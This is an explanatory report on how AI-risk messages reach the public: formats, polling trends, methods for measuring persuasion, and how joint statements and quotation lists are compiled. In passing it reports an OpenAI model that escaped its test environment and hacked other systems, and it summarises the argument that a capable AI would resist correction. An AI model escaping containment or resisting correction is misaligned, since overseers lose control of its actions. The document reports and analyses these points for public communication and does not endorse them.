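# How documentaries, explainers and compiled expert statements communicate AI risk to the public

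## The formats, the message and the audience

AI risk communication means telling people outside the field what harm artificial intelligence (AI) may do, how likely that harm is and what could prevent it. Campaign groups, filmmakers, journalists, researchers and some AI companies repeatedly use a few formats: short statements signed by well-known people, documentaries, clips from television interviews and long YouTube videos. They generally hope that audiences will learn more and worry about the right things, and that governments will respond. Researchers know much less about how often that happens than the volume of material might suggest.

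### What people are trying to convey

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The usual argument is roughly that companies are building systems that may come to outperform people at most tasks, that nobody has a reliable method for making such systems pursue exactly what their makers intend, and that a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction. No such catastrophe has happened, so communicators have to rely on arguments, analogies and expert statements.

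Immediate harms are damage that AI does already or will do soon, such as biased decisions, misinformation, job loss and harm to children. Communicators can illustrate them with specific cases, including names and dates. In October 2025, Travis M., in *What’s scaring people about AI?*, had 403 Americans from an online recruitment platform rate 16 worries about AI, one at a time. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were rated highest. The distinction between immediate harms and existential risk is blurry, though. The same list included autonomous weapons, the concentration of power and gradually handing decisions over to machines, any of which might begin as an immediate harm and become permanent.

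The remaining subject is AI's benefits, such as earlier diagnosis, faster drug discovery and new science. Audiences already believe in some of them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI, although pessimism outweighed optimism overall.

### The formats

Compiled expert statements gather experts' words as evidence. They include lists of quotations, edited clips of many speakers, and joint statements, in which many people sign one short text. The best-known joint statement is the single sentence on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published in May 2023. Compiled statements are meant to show readers who cannot judge the technical argument that many qualified people accept it.

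A feature documentary is a non-fiction film long enough to fill a cinema slot (the Academy that awards the Oscars sets the cutoff at 40 minutes). Chris Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) is an early example about AI. A short film is a standalone work below that length, and it may be fiction. One fictional example is *Slaughterbots* (2017), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell made with the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit. In it, a company demonstrates palm-sized drones that pick out their victims by face recognition, and the film then shows what happens when other people get hold of them.

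A news clip is a piece of broadcast journalism, often an interview excerpt, that people watch and share separately from the original programme. Clips of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, discussing the dangers of AI on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in October 2023 are typical. An explainer is an article, video or talk made mainly to help its audience understand how something works. One example is the video *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* (2025), in which the YouTube channel AI in Context, run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario for the next few years of AI development.

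These categories overlap. A documentary usually contains a montage of experts, and its trailer circulates as a clip. The messenger, the person or organisation the audience thinks a message comes from, can also vary within a format. Someone watching Hinton on *60 Minutes* may credit the warning to Hinton or to CBS. So comparing two real products, such as a film and a signed statement, nearly always means comparing several things at once.

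### A short history

In the 2010s the public heard about existential risk from AI mostly through celebrities. Elon Musk said at MIT in October 2014 that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", and two months later Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Bill Gates voiced concern soon afterwards. These men were famous for business and physics rather than AI research, and the AI systems of the day gave sceptics little reason for alarm. Most people's picture of the danger came from films such as *The Terminator*. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such films help audiences imagine losing control of machines but also make the idea look like a blockbuster plot.

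After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could try a capable system at home. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months, and the extinction statement followed in May. The signatories now included people who had built the technology. Press coverage was heavy, but it is less clear that the public followed it up. Search data are a crude measure of concern, since people can worry about something without looking it up, but Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through both statements and the international summit at Bletchley Park that autumn. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide after long conversations with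 a chatbot.

By 2025 much of the effort had moved to YouTube. That April a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems speed up AI research until humans lose control of it. Several channels turned the story into long explainers, some of which drew millions of views. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book with an even blunter message, came out in September. *The AI Doc* opened in US cinemas in 2026.

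### Understanding, concern, trust and salience

A film can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to keep its possible effects apart.

Understanding is what a person can correctly say about how AI works or why someone thinks it is dangerous. Pollsters rarely test understanding and mostly ask people to rate their own. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. The increase could reflect real learning or just familiarity with chatbots.

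Concern is how worried a person says they are, whereas risk perception is how likely or how severe they judge a danger to be. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% may report more worry than someone who puts it at 30%.

In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) use earlier researchers' distinction between trust in a technology, which depends on whether it works, and trust in the scientists and companies behind it, which depends on what people think their intentions are. Communication also involves a third kind of trust, in the messenger.

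Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think matter. Political scientists care about it because politicians can safely ignore a concern that doesn't affect how people vote.

A person can score high on some of these measures and low on others. An accountant who uses a chatbot every day might have a good sense of its typical mistakes, trust it with a spreadsheet and fear what AI will do to the job market, yet answer "rent" when a pollster asks what candidates should talk about. The accountant's understanding and concern are high, but the issue's salience is low. Worry about AI is common among daily users. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* puts the share who are worried at 48%, compared with half of Americans overall.

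Learning more about AI does not reliably make people more afraid of it. Travis M. found no relationship between self-rated knowledge and concern, though only 11 of the 403 participants placed themselves at the extremes of "no knowledge" or expert. Palm and colleagues cite German studies in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and more benefits. An explainer meant to raise alarm might therefore reduce it.

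### Where public opinion stands

The longest consistent survey series comes from the United States, where Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The latest wave, from June 2026, had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the trend by age.

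| Year | More concerned than excited, all adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Almost all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT spread and the 2023 statements appeared in that interval, so the series cannot show which of them mattered. The total has barely changed since, through three years of open letters, videos and books. Over those years, however, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Each age group is a fraction of the sample, so small year-to-year changes deserve little weight, but shifts of that size over three years are probably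 real.

Answers to other questions are similarly gloomy, though the percentages depend a good deal on the options offered. Gallup found that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier and back near the 40% of 2023. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The two figures are less far apart than they look, because Gallup let people answer "equal amounts" and 52% did. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, 40% expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years and 16% positively, although 49% used chatbots themselves.

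Polls have found similar levels of concern about the speed of AI development. In the February Pew survey, 63% said that AI was advancing too quickly, and Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported 64% from an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. Fewer people want to halt development. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what US companies should do, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down.

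Many Americans say they are concerned about existential risk when a pollster asks about it directly. Quinnipiac found 38% very concerned and another 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. However, the poll came out on 30 September 2026, after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, and "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give. When asked to choose, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous agents doing it. Campaigners can truthfully quote the answers to either question, but the two leave rather different impressions.

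Politics may be starting to matter as well. Travis M. found no link between political leaning and overall concern in late 2025. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about that outcome in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% more recently. The two findings do not strictly conflict, since the first study had a small sample and covered 16 worries at once, but the newer YouGov figures are a reason to recheck any claim that AI risk is a non-partisan issue.

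Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries, also found more concern than excitement, but attitudes differ a lot between richer and poorer countries. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 38% of people in advanced economies think the benefits outweigh the risks and 37% think the reverse. In emerging economies, half think the benefits are greater.

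### A worry that rarely comes first

The clearest evidence of how much AI matters to people outside the United States comes from the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI and two of whose staff co-wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland, and it published the full results as *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI will benefit humanity, yet they ranked it below unemployment, mental health, climate change and war as a problem. When the questions tied AI to everyday life, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people see AI less as a problem in itself than as one more part of a system that is making their lives harder.

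This reading suits Seismic, which wants campaigners to talk about jobs and children, but the evidence for AI's low ranking does not come only from Seismic. In July 2026, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. Economic issues took 29%, government ethics and reform 9% and immigration 7%; AI fell below the 4% needed to appear in the published list. In late October, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

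By contrast, GZERO Media (2026) reported on a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. This result is hard to compare with Seismic's because the surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so it may not mean that concern has risen since Seismic's fieldwork. Asking about the next five years prompts people to think about what is coming, and naming several top concerns is easier than naming the one that should decide an election.

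Many American voters also do not yet side with either party on AI. Daniller and colleagues asked people which party they agreed with on twelve policy areas. On AI, 51% said neither, by far the highest share of any area. The budget deficit came next, at 33%.

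## How the effect of a message on an audience is measured

Polls can track what the public thinks about AI, but they are poor at explaining changes such as the jump in American concern between 2022 and 2023. Measuring the effect of a particular film or statement requires questioning people who saw it, and preferably similar people who did not. Communicators often use weaker measures because they are much cheaper.

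### Views and minutes watched

View counts are the easiest figure to get, but they have recently become less informative. YouTube (2026) announced that from 24 August 2026 it would count a view from the first frame in every format, even if the video started automatically because a cursor was resting on the thumbnail. The old measure, which required a click or a few seconds of watching, is still recorded as an "engaged view". Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Changes How It Counts Views On Long-Form & Live* points out that the audience cannot see this figure. The public counter also includes rewatches. A video with five million views in late 2026 may therefore have had quite a different audience from one with the same count in 2025.

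Minutes watched are a somewhat better measure. Abramovitch and Chen, in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, compared AI safety channels by multiplying views by video length and by the share of a video that people watch on average. They assumed that share was 33% unless a creator supplied better data, so a million views of a 40-minute video would come to about 13 million minutes. They then used their own judgement to adjust the total for the importance of the audience, how well the message came across and how far they agreed with it. In the comments, one creator disputed both the scores and the data, reporting that people watched an average of only 12% of the most viewed podcasts on the creator's channel.

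*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* raises the more basic objection that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the aim is for people to act. Minutes watched also don't show what viewers thought, since someone might watch all 40 minutes to make fun of the video.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

One way to measure a message's effect is to ask the audience. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 people one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI and asked whether it had affected their concern. They spent about three minutes on the exercise, and 79% reported being more concerned. Wilson took this as confirmation that public attitudes are easy to influence.

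The study's answer options included three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less concerned", and 20 of the participants were friends and family. Everyone read something alarming, so there was no comparison group. The question itself would also be a problem, even in a much larger study.

Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, discuss a 2017 poll about Roy Moore, a US Senate candidate in Alabama whom several women had accused of sexual misconduct. Asked how the allegations affected their vote, 29% of respondents said they were now more likely to support Moore. The allegations probably did not win Moore all those votes. Graham and Coppock argue that people used the question to say they supported Moore anyway. Similarly, a reader who was already worried about AI may tick "more concerned" to express that worry, even if the text did not increase it.

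Graham and Coppock checked self-reports of attitude change against randomised experiments. The usual question got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of 20 comparisons, according to the corrected figures in the *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)*. Graham and Coppock propose asking people for their opinion now, and then what it would have been without the information. That version got the direction wrong in 3 of 20 comparisons, though it still relies on people guessing what they would have thought. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* describes a similar test on concern about a new COVID variant, in which 39% said they were more concerned when asked directly, compared with 17% under the alternative wording.

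### Before and after: the Harvard event

A pre-post design asks the same people the same question before and after they receive a message, so researchers don't have to guess how their answers changed. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, has used this design on articles and news clips about AI. The best documented recent case is a live event that Kestin and Soares both took part in and analysed in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

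On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the book's argument. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin raised counterarguments gathered from colleagues, such as that models trained on human writing may be better placed to interpret human values. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

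About 180 people attended the event. Before and after it, they could answer an anonymous poll on their phones. The poll asked them to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares matched the before and after answers of 89 people.

The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, reported as a rise from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the overall change. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. With such wide ranges, the median can jump 20 points when a few people near the middle move up one range.

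| Prior familiarity with the topic | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone (including one complete newcomer) | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

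Only about an hour separated the two polls, so outside news is an unlikely explanation for the change. 29 people raised their answers and 6 lowered them, which is too lopsided to attribute to chance. Something about the evening caused the rise, perhaps the arguments, but perhaps also sitting in a sympathetic crowd or knowing which answer the speaker hoped for. Anonymous polling reduces this social pressure but, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, does not remove it.

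It is much harder to draw conclusions about people who did not attend, because those who chose to come were not typical. This audience put the risk at 50% before anyone had spoken, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. On arrival, 93% already agreed with the wording of the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70% of US voters in a poll from that year and roughly 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Another 40 people answered the first poll but not the second. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second poll, those who answered both would appear more persuaded than the whole audience was.

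The pattern by familiarity is the most interesting result and the least reliable. The "newcomers" are 15 people, of whom nine moved up, and the fall among self-described experts comes from two people. The organisers also asked about familiarity only after the talk. Someone it had just persuaded might look back and feel they had known only a little, which alone could produce some of the pattern. The pattern does not look like a ceiling effect, because the groups gave similar estimates beforehand. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could engage better with the counterarguments, but it seems at least as likely that they had already heard the arguments in the talk.

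The share of participants who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign of real belief change, but a persuasive speaker could also make people more confident in a wrong answer.

### Adding a comparison group

Unlike the Harvard study, a randomised experiment assigns people at random to see the message or not, so the groups should be alike on average in every other respect, including ones nobody thought to ask about. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that researchers can then attribute differences in the groups' answers to the message, plus some random noise.

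The quantity they estimate is the average treatment effect. For any one person, the effect of a film is the difference between the answer they would give after seeing it and the answer they would give without it. Nobody can observe both. Random assignment gets around this at the level of groups, where the average treatment effect is simply the difference in mean outcomes:

*average treatment effect = mean answer in the message group − mean answer in the control group*

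In a hypothetical experiment, a thousand people rate their concern about AI from 0 to 10. Half of them, chosen at random, then watch a documentary about AI, and the other half watch one about volcanoes.

| Mean concern (invented) | Before | Straight after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI film | 5.0 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Volcano film (control) | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

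In a hypothetical experiment, concern about AI rises by 0.9 points among people who watch a film about it and by 0.3 in the control group, perhaps because answering questions about AI made people think about it. The film's effect is therefore 0.6 points, and a pre-post study, which has no control group, would have overstated it by half. Over the next month, an AI scandal fills the news and concern rises in both groups, but the difference between them shrinks to 0.3 points. Half of the film's effect has therefore faded. Researchers who tracked only the viewers would see their concern still rising and wrongly conclude that the effect was growing.

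An average shift of 0.6 points might mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in ten moved six points and the rest didn't move. The measured effect also depends on what the control group is given. A film that shows a clear effect when the control group gets material about volcanoes might show none when the control group reads a decent newspaper article on AI.

Researchers can randomly assign people to different messages and ask for their views before and after. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants gave their views, read a packet of articles and then answered again. The packets differed in whether they described AI in human-like terms. The study also included a "Doomsday" packet about large-scale risks, to check that one reading session could shift views enough for the survey to detect. Without this check, a null result could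 just mean that the survey was not sensitive enough.

Asking people the same questions before and after a message makes estimates of its effect more precise than asking only afterwards, because it removes much of the variation between people. But the earlier questions may also reveal the study's purpose or make people stick to their first answers. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston tested this in 2021 and, according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), found similar effects with and without the earlier questions. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* cautions that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly practised survey-takers.

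### Pleasing the researcher, and who answers surveys

A demand effect arises when participants guess what the researcher wants and adjust their answers. Random assignment doesn't remove it. When asked how frightening AI is, someone who has just watched a frightening film about AI can guess the expected answer more easily than someone who watched the film about volcanoes.

Demand effects, in which participants respond as they think the researchers want, seem to be fairly small, at least online. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, repeated five earlier experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers hoped to find. This made little difference to the results. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed the wider evidence and also concluded that the likely impact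 is limited and that good design can normally deal with it.

The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses a less comforting possibility, that people failed to act on the hints because they barely read them. If so, they presumably barely read the messages either, and experiments would tend to underestimate a message's effect on someone who is paying attention. None of this helps much with the Harvard event, where the author was there in person.

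Most of these participants come from paid online panels, whose members answer surveys for small sums. Researchers can recruit cheaply this way; Wilson got 80 people for about $126. They can correct for some of the skew with quotas and weights. In their test of messages about AI, Trippenbach and colleagues weighted by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. But weighting cannot correct for traits the researchers did not ask about, such as comfort with technology, and people who spend their spare time on online surveys may well be unusual in that respect.

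Random assignment gives a fair comparison within a paid panel, but people outside the panel might react differently. Panel members also have to sit through the message to get paid, whereas people at home can close the tab. An experiment might find that a film has a large effect on people who watch all of it, but the film could still change very few minds if most viewers leave after five minutes.

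### How much is left later

The strongest of the common designs is a randomised experiment that questions both groups again after days, weeks or months. The main general evidence on how long effects last comes from *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017), which reports 18 such experiments, most of them repeats of published studies on political subjects. On average, 44% of the original effect remained after about ten days.

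The effects of some messages lasted much better than those of others. Coppock treats an opinion as a weighted sum of considerations. Framing, which stresses one aspect of an issue, temporarily increases the weight of a consideration the person already had in mind. New information adds a consideration, so its effect should last longer. Coppock sorted the experiments by how durable this theory implied their effects would be, and registered many of the predictions in advance. The effects kept 18% of their size where Coppock had predicted weak persistence, 34% where he had predicted moderate persistence and 58% where he had predicted strong persistence. Large initial effects did not last better than small ones.

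The individual results are noisier. Research findings on whether the death penalty deters crime kept 93% of their effect. A message about what economists agree on kept only 15%, which is not encouraging for consensus messages, although this was one experiment about economic policy. Coppock ran three of the experiments both on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and on a nationally representative sample. In two of the three, the effect lasted considerably better on Mechanical Turk, so such platforms may overstate how long a message's effect lasts, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

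One of Coppock's experiments used newspaper opinion pieces and included a third survey. The effect was 52% of its original size after 10 days and 50% after 30, so nearly all the loss came in the first 10 days. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a similar result for chatbot conversations about British politics, with 36% to 42% of the effect remaining after a month.

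Longer follow-ups are rare and less encouraging. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, randomly assigned people to text conversations with AI systems or with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. They contacted 2,782 of these people again after a median of ten months. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 percentage points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the AI systems' effect from 12.9 points to 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they want to hear.

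The effect of repeated exposure can also fade. In a pilot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers assigned 4,423 people to one of two versions of a chatbot. When social media came up, one version was instructed to argue that it was good for mental health and the other to give a balanced account. At week 3, with these instructions still active, the groups' answers differed by 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The gap was 0.10 at week 6. Nine weeks after the instructions ended, it was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant.

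An effect that is no longer statistically significant at follow-up may still exist. Coppock cites an older experiment whose effect fell from 0.71 to 0.41 on a seven-point scale in ten days. Only about half the participants came back, and the second estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the first. Dropouts can also bias the result if the message affects who returns. None of these messages were about existential risk, and hardly any were films. Follow-up studies of climate and nuclear films are closer in format, but audiences understood those dangers rather differently from AI risk.

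### Choosing between messages

A campaign with 18 draft slogans is unlikely to pay for 18 experiments, but it can rank the slogans more cheaply with maximum difference scaling. Respondents repeatedly see different small sets of messages and pick the most and least compelling in each. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans 15 questions with four messages each, so each respondent saw each of the 18 messages a little over three times on average. In the simplest scoring method, a message that people pick as most compelling 40% of the time and least compelling 10% of the time gets +30.

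Forcing a choice helps because people asked to rate messages one by one tend to give them all high marks. But the scores are only relative, so one of the 18 slogans would come top even if all of them were useless. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people likely to act, for instance by signing a petition, but their respondents were predicting their own behaviour. Graham and Coppock's results suggest treating such predictions with caution.

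In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they watch or listen, and the moment-by-moment record of their reactions helps identify the sentence where a script loses people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups that the research firm held in July and August 2026. The first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophic risk plausible, and conservatives were unconvinced. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

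The new material may well have been better, but Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. News of the incident had also come out between the rounds, although most participants had not heard about it. The summary gives no sample sizes, and there was no control group. A campaign could reasonably use the second script on this evidence, but it would need an experiment to test whether the script changes anyone's mind for longer than the session.

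## How joint statements and quotation collections are made

The warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei that Engagious cut from its script are typical of the material used in compiled expert statements. The compiler has to choose a claim, word it, decide whose names to seek and which to put first, and plan the release. Readers usually see only the finished statement, but these choices largely determine what the names are evidence for.

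### The 22-word statement

The Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement on 30 May 2023. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

The Center for AI Safety kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short so that as many people as possible could agree with it. In the preamble, the organisers explain that they wanted to make it easier to voice concern about severe risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take them seriously. Concern becomes common knowledge when people know that others share it. Two researchers who fear extinction may each keep quiet to avoid looking like a crank, and a public list lets each of them see that the other is worried too.

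The sentence includes no probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would happen. People who put the risk at 1% and at 50% could therefore both sign it, as could supporters and opponents of pausing AI. That probably helped the organisers recruit the heads of companies building the technology, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

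The sentence also compares priorities rather than probabilities. A signatory might think extinction from AI far less likely than nuclear war and still believe that governments neglect it. People retelling the statement tend to lose this distinction, including its organisers. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The campaign group ControlAI, on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, retells the statement as top experts saying that AI poses "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war".

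Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of release. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. Few readers will scroll through hundreds of names, so the order matters almost as much as the recruitment. The organisers put Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio first, followed by the company heads, and labelled everyone either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Hassabis and Amodei are in the first group and Altman is in the second.

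The press release also says that no leaders from Meta had signed. Most campaigners disclose less about who is missing. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* notes that Yann LeCun, then at Meta, did not sign. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning.

### Longer letters and larger demands

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's March letter, ran to nearly 600 words. It called for a pause on all systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. It also asked whether people should "automate away all the jobs" or build minds that might replace humans, and it proposed governance measures such as new regulators and liability for harm caused by AI.

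The letter made many claims, so signatories had plenty to disagree with. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and the other signatories first heard of it when someone asked them to sign. Within days the institute was explaining why some of them had hedged, and it conceded that not all of them agreed with the letter "a hundred percent". A signature on a long letter is therefore weak evidence that the person accepts any particular sentence in it.

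People also maliciously added signatures that were not theirs after someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release. The Future of Life Institute now counts a signature as verified only if its staff have been in direct contact with the person or can link to a public declaration. It puts the rest through email verification, spam filters and a staff review.

For its superintelligence statement of October 2025, the institute returned to a short text but added a demand. The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists among the first signatories Hinton and Bengio, the right-wing broadcasters Steve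 Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the actor Stephen Fry. (The institute's website dates the statement to September 2025 and this release to March 2026.) The list is good evidence that the demand appeals across politics, but worse evidence about the technical question, since Fry and Bannon know no more about it than most readers.

| Joint statement | Length | What signatories ask for | Signatures |
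|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Nearly 600 words | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models | Over 1,100 at launch; 31,810 in August 2026 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 22 words | Treating extinction risk as a global priority | More than 350 at release |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 30 words | A ban until there is scientific consensus and public support | 71,390 or 134,015 in summer 2026 |

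The pause letter's signature count at launch comes from Fortune (2023). *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) reports that the total had passed 30,000 by the first anniversary, so it has barely grown since.

The Future of Life Institute gives two different signature totals for its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The counter on the statement's page stood at 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 people who had signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. The institute's main website gave 134,015 in both June and August. The higher figure is probably not a live count, since it was the same in both months, but that doesn't explain why it is nearly twice as large. Anyone quoting a total should say which page it came from.

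Newer statements rely less on scientific authority. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a 2026 call for a global slowdown, was signed by YouTube creators and lists their subscriber numbers where an academic statement would list university positions. Some of the creators explain why they signed. One cites AI models that escaped a test environment, another cites misinformation, and a third cites environmental concerns. A reader who saw only the names might assume that all three fear extinction.

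People who disagree about where AI is heading can also sign the same statement because they oppose the same company. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, released in November 2026, accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while using "safety branding" to win over investors and the public. Its signatories include Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, best known for promoting faster AI development.

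### Quotation lists and edited clips

The signatories of a joint statement agree to a common text. In a quotation collection, the compiler chooses the speakers, the sentences, and where each quotation begins and ends, usually without asking anyone.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later, the news outlet Zeteo published *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a list of nine experts giving similar warnings. Its full headline shows that Zeteo selected experts who had warned that AI "could kill us all very soon", so their agreement is not evidence of how common the opinion is. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) covered the same episode in a less dramatic but more useful way, by setting out who had backed the warning and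 who had rejected it, including the Pentagon.

Campaign groups compile quotations to make a case, and they choose roughly whatever supports it. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) sets Anthropic's public warnings beside its statements to investors. Most of the items link to a source, so readers can check them, but the most quotable one gives only a year. In it, Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%.

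The same page opens with "Experts agree", and the institute's president later writes that "most experts believe" self-improving AI would escape control. Neither claim comes with a survey. The page also quotes the joint statement it is promoting as calling to "curb Anthropic's political influence". That call is not in the text on the statement's own site, so the page either misquotes the statement or quotes an earlier draft.

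Editors of video montages make the same choices, and viewers are less likely to notice. A cut can remove the interviewer's question, or an "if" at the start of the answer. Clips recorded years apart seem to come from the same time unless the editor puts dates on screen. When five people say much the same thing within a minute, viewers may assume that others would agree.

### Out of how many?

The main logical weakness of all these products is that they supply a numerator without a denominator. The quantity a reader would like to know is

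*share of experts who hold a view = experts who hold it ÷ all experts in the field*

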